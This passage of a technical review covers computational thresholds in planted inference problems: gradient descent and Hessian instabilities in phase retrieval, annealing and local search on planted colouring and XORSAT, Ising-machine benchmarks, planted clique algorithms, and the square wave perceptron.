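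Hidden directions can be divided into easy and hard ones. A direction is easy if the labels, perhaps after a transformation, reveal on average the sign of the input's projection onto it. Some directions become easy only once the network has learned others. Gradient descent can learn easy directions in a number of steps that does not depend on N. If the label is a generic symmetric function of two projections, the sum of the two directions is easy and their difference is hard. In phase retrieval, the only hidden direction is hard because the label is the same for both signs of the projection.

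Montanari and Wang proved that gradient descent has no overlap with the hard directions after any fixed number of steps, in the limit of large N. During these steps it still fits the training data, which changes the Hessian. They calculate the threshold in three stages:

- The DMFT equations give the joint distribution of projections and labels after t steps.
- Random matrix theory turns this distribution into the spectrum of the Hessian and gives the α at which a negative eigenvalue with an informative eigenvector separates from the bulk.
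- Letting t grow gives the predicted threshold for learning.

The strategy resembles the calculation for threshold states, but uses DMFT instead of the replica approximation. Montanari and Wang proved the result for the Hessian at fixed t, even though the Hessian is computed from the same data used in training. The final claim, that an unstable direction leads to learning over order log N steps, rests on a heuristic argument supported by simulations.

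Their main numerical examples are phase retrieval with a single unit and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They compare GeLU, a smooth activation function that passes large positive inputs and suppresses negative ones, with a function that is close to z² near zero and levels off at 9.

| Activation | Threshold at the start | After 10 steps | Extrapolated to long times |
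|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| Nearly quadratic | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In simulations with N between 1,000 and 4,000, the fraction of runs that reached an overlap of 0.5 rose sharply near the extrapolated values. The simulations match the extrapolation much better here than they do for the normalised loss at similar sizes. One likely reason is that the thresholds at the start and at long times are closer together, differing by a factor of 1.4 for GeLU and 1.8 for the nearly quadratic function, compared with almost 6 for the normalised loss with a = 1. Small problems therefore have a narrower range in which to succeed early.

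The activation function shifts the threshold, although the step sizes also differed because Montanari and Wang tuned them separately. The starting point matters more. With the optimal spectral start, the GeLU unit succeeded at about a fifth of the α it needed from a random start. The calculated threshold also depends on the loss, the step size and the network's fixed parameters.

For wide networks, the lowest part of the Hessian's spectrum splits approximately into one block per unit, with an error of order 1/K. Each block has its own threshold, and the network's threshold is the lowest of these. The single-unit examples do not measure how much having more units helps.

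The thresholds in these examples are all far above 0.5. Montanari and Wang explain the gap by comparing gradient descent to a spectral method whose weights are set early in training. Only one choice of these weights is optimal, and there is no reason to expect training to produce it. In the extreme case of tiny initial network weights and a quadratic activation, gradient descent amounts to a spectral method whose weights depend only on the loss. For the Huber loss, none of these spectral weights pushes the estimate away from measurement vectors with small labels, and the optimal method relies on that push.

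The calculation also explains grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later begins to predict new data well. A GeLU unit with N = 5,000 showed this at α = 10, where the overlap rose after about 300 steps. The overlap rose after about 100 steps at α = 15 and never rose at α = 5. The delay grows near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue that drives the escape approaches zero there.

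### Which lessons carry over to wide networks

With N or more quadratic units, no minima with positive loss remain, so an optimiser no longer benefits from being able to escape them. That ability probably explains much of persistent SGD's advantage over gradient descent in the single-unit experiments, and the advantage may not hold for a wide network. The remaining question is which zero-loss solution an optimiser reaches. SGD's noise vanishes at every such solution, whether or not it recovers the signal, so the noise cannot move the network away from a wrong one. It might still influence which solution the network reaches, but none of these studies compared SGD with gradient descent on wide networks in phase retrieval.

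However, the single unit is hard to train because gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the solution, not because the solution is isolated. With enough data, a wide network also has only one matrix A that fits. Its perfect solutions are connected only because many sets of weights produce this matrix, and all of them make the same predictions. Gradient descent finds the matrix because the extra units remove the points where it would otherwise get stuck.

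Learning is still hard to start with extra hidden units. The labels do not contain the sign of the projection, so the overlap has to grow from its random initial value over order log N steps, and weak recovery remains impossible below α = 0.5 however many units the network has. The loss and the starting point also still matter, and an unstable direction of the Hessian still explains how learning begins.

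The disappearance of the traps is harder to generalise, because the proof for N or more units requires the output to depend linearly on A, which happens only with quadratic activations. For GeLU and other common activation functions, the loss is not a convex function of A, and a wide network may still have minima that trap gradient descent.

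## Planted colouring, XORSAT and clique: annealing and local search

In the problems so far, the unknowns are real numbers and most of the algorithms follow a gradient. Many other planted problems have discrete unknowns, such as bits or colours, so there is no gradient. The simplest algorithm for them picks one unknown at random and changes it if doing so does not increase the loss. This local search can also get trapped in bad minima, and researchers measure how much data it needs to avoid them.

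### Planted colouring

Colouring a network means giving each node one of q colours so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. To plant a solution, the designer colours the N nodes at random, then adds M links between random pairs of differently coloured nodes. The algorithm receives only the links. Its loss is the number of links between nodes of the same colour, which is zero for the planted colouring. The average number of links per node, c = 2M/N, sets the difficulty.

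(Swapping the names of the colours changes nothing, so the overlap compares the two colourings after the best renaming.)

*Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) studies planted colouring with five colours. With unlimited computation, one can detect the planted colouring when c is above 13.23. Belief propagation, the message-passing method for sparse networks from which AMP derives, repeatedly updates the probability of each colour at each node using the current probabilities at neighbouring nodes. It can detect the planted colouring only when c is above 16.

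The value 16 comes from tracking how a small bias passes between neighbours. Suppose every node has a slight extra probability ε of taking its planted colour. If a node's planted colour is red, its neighbours are planted with the other four colours, so each neighbour's probability of being red is reduced by ε/4 on average. Each neighbour therefore raises the node's own probability of being red by a quarter of that, or ε/16. With c neighbours the new bias is cε/16, which is larger than ε if c is above 16. For q colours the threshold is (q − 1)².

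### Simulated annealing and its replicated version

The Metropolis algorithm adds thermal noise to local search. It always accepts a change that does not increase the loss, and it accepts one that increases the loss by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi ran annealing on ten networks of 100,000 nodes for each value of c, lowering T by 10⁻⁷ after each sweep (N attempted changes). Every run found the planted colouring above c = 18, and none did below it. According to an earlier study, annealing works from c = 16.

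Two critical temperatures explain the result. When T is high, the algorithm wanders among colourings unrelated to the planted one. This uninformed state becomes unstable towards the planted colouring below the temperature given by

exp(−1/T) = (c − 16)/(c + 4),

which is 0.33 at c = 17, 0.42 at c = 18 and 0.49 at c = 19. Glassy states appear below another temperature, 0.454 at c = 19. Annealing at c = 19 therefore reaches the instability first and moves to the planted colouring. The two temperatures cross at c = 18. For smaller c, the glassy states appear first and trap the algorithm for a time exponential in N.

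The glassy states do not affect belief propagation, which uses the exact rule that generated the network. For annealing, that rule corresponds to T = 0, but a local search run at T = 0 from the start does much worse. Angelini and colleagues found that such a search needs a value of c that grows with log N.

Replicated annealing performs as well as belief propagation. It runs several copies of the system on the same network and lowers the loss slightly whenever two copies give a node the same colour. The search then favours larger groups of similar colourings. Above c = 13.23, the group around the planted colouring is larger than any single glassy state.

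At c = 17 and N = 100,000, ordinary annealing failed on all ten networks, while two coupled copies succeeded on nine. The estimated threshold is about 16, where the two critical temperatures calculated for the coupled system cross. This is strong numerical evidence but not a proof.

| Method, five colours | Links per node needed |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 13.23 |
| Belief propagation | 16 |
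| Replicated annealing | about 16 |
| Simulated annealing | about 18 |
| Local search at T = 0 | grows with log N |

As in phase retrieval, small simulations make the weaker algorithm look better than it is. At c = 17, ordinary annealing found the planted colouring for N = 1,000 and N = 10,000 and failed only at N = 100,000, so a benchmark that stopped at 10,000 nodes would have put the threshold in the wrong place. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi traced the size effect to the temperature at which the uninformed state becomes unstable, which is considerably higher in small networks, while the temperature at which glassy states appear hardly changes with size.

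### Batches of links

Angelini and colleagues compared batch noise with thermal noise and found that it leads to the same threshold of 18. For each attempted change, their SGD-like search draws a random fraction B of the links and accepts the change if the loss on those links does not increase. At c = 19 and N = 10,000, the search found the signal with B = 0.90, wandered without finding it at B = 0.86 and got stuck in a glassy state at B = 0.95.

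They matched each B to the Metropolis temperature that gave the same loss on the early plateau. The average times to find the planted colouring then also agreed for N = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. These times, measured in sweeps, grew roughly in proportion to N, so the number of attempted changes grew almost as N².

The match is close but not exact. At B = 0.92, a change that breaks one link and repairs none passes only if the broken link is outside the batch, which has probability 0.08. A change that breaks two links and repairs one passes with probability 0.14. Metropolis at the matched temperature of 0.49 accepts either change with probability 0.13, because both increase the loss by 1.

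The best batch size is much larger here than in phase retrieval, where half the data worked well. Angelini and colleagues point out that a sparse network splits into disconnected pieces when the batch leaves out too many links. They also chose a value of c close to the threshold, where the range of useful batch sizes is narrow.

### Planted XORSAT

In XORSAT, the unknowns are N bits and each piece of data is a parity equation, such as

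x₁ + x₅ + x₈ = 1 (mod 2).

In planted XORSAT, the designer picks a hidden string of bits, chooses random groups of three and records whether each group's sum is even or odd. Each group gives one equation. The loss is the number of equations that a candidate string violates, and the number of equations per bit corresponds to α.

Local search gets almost no guidance at the start. If a candidate has overlap m with the hidden string, counting each bit as 1 or −1, it satisfies on average a fraction (1 + m³)/2 of the equations. With 60 percent of the bits correct, m is 0.2 and the fraction is 50.4 percent, barely above the 50 percent of a random guess. A link function with information exponent 3 gives the same dependence on m³.

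Message passing has a similar problem. An equation gives information about one bit only if the algorithm already has some about the other two. If those two each have a small bias ε, the equation gives the third a bias of only order ε². The uninformed state is therefore stable at any fixed number of equations per bit.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves the problem in time of order N³ or less. It adds equations together to eliminate the unknowns one by one, and finds the hidden string whenever the equations determine it. The failure of local search and message passing therefore does not prove that a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm. Lattice reduction is a similar exception in noiseless phase retrieval.

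Elimination is as fragile as lattice reduction, because adding equations together also spreads any errors in them. In *How we are leading a 3-XORSAT challenge*, Bernaschi, Bisson and colleagues (2021) note that a slight change to the problem makes elimination useless without changing how local algorithms behave. The contest they describe therefore excluded Gaussian elimination and any method derived from it.

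### Benchmarks of Ising machines

XORSAT is a convenient test for solvers that do not exploit its linear structure, because the answer is easy for the benchmark's designers to find but hard for the solvers. Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues (2021), in *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers*, used it to compare Ising machines, which are devices or programs that minimise a loss whose two-valued variables interact in pairs.

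In their instances, every equation contains three bits and every bit appears in three equations, so there are as many equations as bits. Converting the equations to pairwise interactions requires one extra bit per equation, which doubles the problem size to n = 2N.

The landscape resembles a golf course, with a single deep hole in a huge, nearly flat area. Judging from the energies that Bernaschi and colleagues report, a local search typically gets stuck while still violating slightly under 2 percent of the equations. The main difficulty is finding the one hole among exponentially many places that look equally good, rather than crossing high barriers.

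Kowalsky and colleagues measured the time to solution, which is the total running time needed for a 99 percent chance of finding the answer at least once. If a run lasts a time t and succeeds with probability p, this is

t × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

A solver that succeeds in 1 percent of its runs needs about 458 runs for a 99 percent chance of at least one success. For each problem size, the researchers chose the run length that minimised the total time needed to reach that chance. Runs that are too long for small problems inflate their solution times, so solution time appears to grow more slowly with n than it does.

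Every solver's time grew exponentially, as 10^(an + b). The table gives the growth rate a, with an uncertainty of two standard deviations.

| Solver | Growth rate a | Extra bits that make the time ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-greedy search on a graphics processor | 0.0171 ± 0.0007 | 58 |
| Fujitsu Digital Annealer | 0.0190 ± 0.0004* | 53 |
| Toshiba Simulated Bifurcation Machine | 0.0234 ± 0.0008* | 43 |
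| Parallel tempering on one processor core | 0.0248 ± 0.0002 | 40 |
| MemComputing (simulated) | 0.025 ± 0.002 | 40 |
| D-Wave Advantage quantum annealer | 0.08 ± 0.04 | about 13 |

(Values with an asterisk are for the time within which the solver handles three quarters of the instances. The others are for the median instance.)

Going from 100 to 200 bits multiplies the median time by about 50 for the quasi-greedy search and by about 300 for parallel tempering, a Metropolis method that swaps copies between temperatures. For the quantum annealer, the central estimate is a factor of 100 million, with a large uncertainty.

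Kowalsky and colleagues attribute part of the quantum annealer's result to noise and to its limited wiring, which forces it to represent one bit with a chain of several physical bits. An ideal quantum annealer working on the original three-bit equations would have a growth rate of about 0.035. A schedule that slows down at the hardest point could lower this to 0.017, matching the best classical solver.

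The winning solver, by Bernaschi and colleagues, always flips a chosen bit if two or three of its equations are violated, flips it with probability 0.055 if only one is, and never flips it if none is. No equation is violated at the solution, so the solver's randomness disappears there, as the noise of SGD does in phase retrieval.

The solver also ran 327,680 copies from different random starts. This suits a golf-course landscape, where a few starts lead to the solution quickly and most never reach it. Kowalsky and colleagues attribute a speedup of about 100,000 times to this parallel computation. The solver also worked on the original equations, while the other solvers worked on the pairwise version, which has twice as many bits.

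The ranking covers only machines from 2020 on one kind of problem, and Kowalsky and colleagues warn that it may not hold for others. *VeloxQ* (2025), a paper on a newer solver of the same name, still uses the instances. It compares solvers by how far their best loss is from the optimum, and simulated bifurcation ended almost 15 percent away on large problems. In a golf-course landscape, however, a small remaining loss is weak evidence that a solver is close to the solution.

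### Planted clique

A clique is a group of nodes in which every pair has a link. In the planted clique problem, the designer links each pair of N nodes with probability ½, then picks k nodes at random and adds all the missing links between them. The algorithm must find these k nodes, which is easier when k is larger.

Ordinary random networks contain cliques of about 2 log₂ N nodes, so the planted clique must be larger than that to be distinguishable. Exhaustive search can then find it, but in a time that grows faster than any power of N. The known efficient methods need the planted clique's size, k, to be of order √N.

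The BBP transition gives this order. The matrix with 1 for each link and −1 for each missing link is the sum of random noise, whose eigenvalues lie between −2√N and 2√N, and a spike of strength k from the clique. Its top eigenvector becomes informative when k exceeds √N.

| Method | Clique size needed | At N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 2 log₂ N | 40 |
| AMP | √(N/e) | 607 |
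| Top eigenvector | √N | 1,000 |
| Local search over sets of k nodes | about N^(2/3) | about 10,000 |

Wein notes that slower polynomial-time algorithms can find planted cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √N, so even AMP is not the best efficient method here.

The local search in the last row keeps a set of exactly k nodes and swaps nodes to increase the number of links within the set. David Gamarnik and Ilias Zadik found that it fails when k is much smaller than N^(2/3). (Part of their argument relies on average counts and is still a conjecture.)

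A rough estimate explains the number. A random set of s nodes contains about ks/N clique nodes. A further clique node has links to all of these, whereas an ordinary node has links to about half, so its advantage is ks/(2N) links. The number of links from any node to the set also varies randomly by about √s/2. The advantage is larger than this variation if

k > N/√s.

For s = k, the condition becomes k > N^(2/3). For N = 1,000,000 and k = 2,000, the search starts with about four clique nodes, and the resulting advantage of two links is too small to detect against a random variation of 22.

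The estimate also suggests that letting the search hold a larger set would help, because the condition on k weakens as s increases. When s is of order N, the condition becomes k > √N up to a constant. In the example, a set of all the nodes gives each clique node an advantage of 1,000 links against a variation of 500. Wein reports that letting the search range over sets much larger than k moves the threshold to √N, and calls this overparameterisation. The larger sets resemble the extra hidden units that make phase retrieval easier for gradient descent.

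*Finding planted cliques using gradient descent* (2023) studies a local search over sets of nodes of any size. According to *A short review on the maximum clique problem algorithms* (2024), the 2023 paper proves that the search, started from the full set of nodes, finds every planted clique larger than a constant times √N in a number of steps proportional to N.

Restricting the search to perfect cliques hurts it even more than fixing the set size. In 1992, Mark Jerrum studied a Metropolis algorithm that adds and removes nodes but always keeps its set a clique. He proved that it can fail when the planted clique is smaller than √N, and for decades researchers assumed that it worked for larger ones. *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022) shows that, when started from the empty set, the algorithm fails to find planted cliques of size N^β for every β below 1.

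Each ordinary node the algorithm adds rules out about half of the other nodes, including half of the planted ones, so the planted nodes remain as rare among the possible additions as they were at the start. According to *Time Lower Bounds for the Metropolis Process and Simulated Annealing* (2023), the proof does not cover every temperature, and the algorithm succeeds in time N^(C log N) for some constant C.

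The failures of these searches are therefore poor evidence about other algorithms. The evidence for a real barrier at √N is the failure of many different methods, including low-degree polynomials. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody has found an efficient algorithm for cliques much smaller than √N. Cryptographers trust the barrier enough to base a public-key encryption scheme on it, in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026).

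### A problem with an adjustable gap

In real phase retrieval, the hard phase extends only from α = 1 to 1.13. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, describe a problem in which the designer can make it as wide as desired. Every entry of the signal is 1 or −1, and the label is only a sign,

y = −sgn(sin(πg/δ)),

where g is the signed projection of the signal. The label flips whenever g passes a multiple of δ, so the values of g form stripes of width δ with alternating labels.

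Each label contains at most one bit of information, so recovering N bits takes at least N labels. The calculated α above which only the signal fits is close to this minimum, rising from 1 for very narrow stripes to 1.245 for very wide ones. AMP's threshold for full recovery is 1.49 for very wide stripes and grows without bound as the stripes narrow.

AMP's difficulty arises at the start of the run. The average of all measurement vectors with the same label points partly towards the signal when the stripes are wide, but when they are narrow, the contributions from neighbouring stripes nearly cancel, both in this average and in the correlations between pairs of entries.

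For a simpler label function that changes sign only at −γ, 0 and γ, both effects vanish exactly at γ = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18. AMP then does no better than a random guess at any fixed α. When γ is close to √(2 ln 2), the recovery threshold is approximately α ≈ 0.68/|γ − √(2 ln 2)|, which gives 6.8 at a distance of 0.1 and 68 at a distance of 0.01.

Below the uniqueness threshold, exponentially many wrong candidates also fit all the labels. To study whether an algorithm can find any of them, Benedetti and colleagues looked for an overlap gap, meaning that there is no group of m perfect fits in which every pair has a certain overlap. Such gaps rule out stable algorithms (those insensitive to small changes in the data). For very narrow stripes, a gap for groups of m appears once α exceeds 1/m. Since m can be arbitrarily large, stable algorithms should fail to fit the labels at any fixed α above zero.

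Benedetti and colleagues note that, in general, no known efficient algorithm recovers the signal below the point where AMP's trapped state becomes unstable. They cite numerical evidence that replicated annealing also fails below this point. XORSAT is their exception because it has an algebraic shortcut. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the square wave perceptron, which they propose as a basis for cryptography.
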